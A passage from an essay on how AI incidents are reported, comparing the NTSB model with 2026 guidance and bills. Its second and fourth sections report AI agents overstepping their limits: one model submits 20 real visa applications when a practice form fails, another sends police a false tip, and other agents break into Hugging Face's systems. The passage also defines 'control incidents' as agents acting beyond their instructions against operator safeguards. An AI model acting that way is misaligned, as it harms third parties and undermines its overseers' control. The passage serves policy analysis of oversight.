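An act of Congress gives the NTSB more protection but does not guarantee enough members. President Trump removed one member in May 2025. In *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, Ryan (2026) reported in August 2026 that another departure would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived by October. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) also reports criticism that national agencies around the world publish too few air accident reports for others to learn from.

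### Incident channels in late 2026

A board can't investigate failures it never hears about. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, and carmakers have a similar duty to NHTSA, but most users of algorithms have no such duty. A series of incidents in 2026 prompted the American government to start building a reporting system for the most advanced AI models.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

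The White House's task force on advanced AI said developers must disclose such incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance and opened channels for reports. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. It also covers near misses, which Article 73 of the EU's AI Act leaves out. Under the guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what happened and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

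Under the guidance, companies investigate themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, shows the limits of this approach with a case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation. The voluntary investigations that followed produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered.

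GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, share lessons with the industry and show that they have fixed the failure. To encourage honest reports, governments would test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. Hoefer observes that a candid report helps both people trying to prevent the next incident and anyone trying to prove what a company knew. Governments could balance these uses by following the NTSB's rule, which keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leaves the underlying facts available to courts.

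Members of Congress have proposed several parts of such a system:

- PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a June bill that would create a reporting duty.
- A July bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce.
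- A bipartisan bill described by Representative Lieu's office would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve model weights and other records for investigators. It would also let regulators restrict or shut down dangerous systems.
- In November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on the proposal closest to Shneiderman's.

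The preservation duty in the Lieu bill would solve one of the main problems with evidence. Placing a board inside an existing department is less promising, since the NTSB started that way and Congress later decided it needed to be independent. Congress can also investigate by itself. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in December that they planned to do so. But politicians lead such inquiries, often to assign blame, which gives engineers a reason to say as little as possible.

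The new federal channels also cover only a small part of what Shneiderman had in mind. A control incident requires an AI agent to go beyond its instructions. The Therac-25, MCAS and the Uber car all killed people while following their programs, and Epic's alarm was following its program when it missed sepsis. A board that investigated only control incidents would have had no reason to examine these cases.
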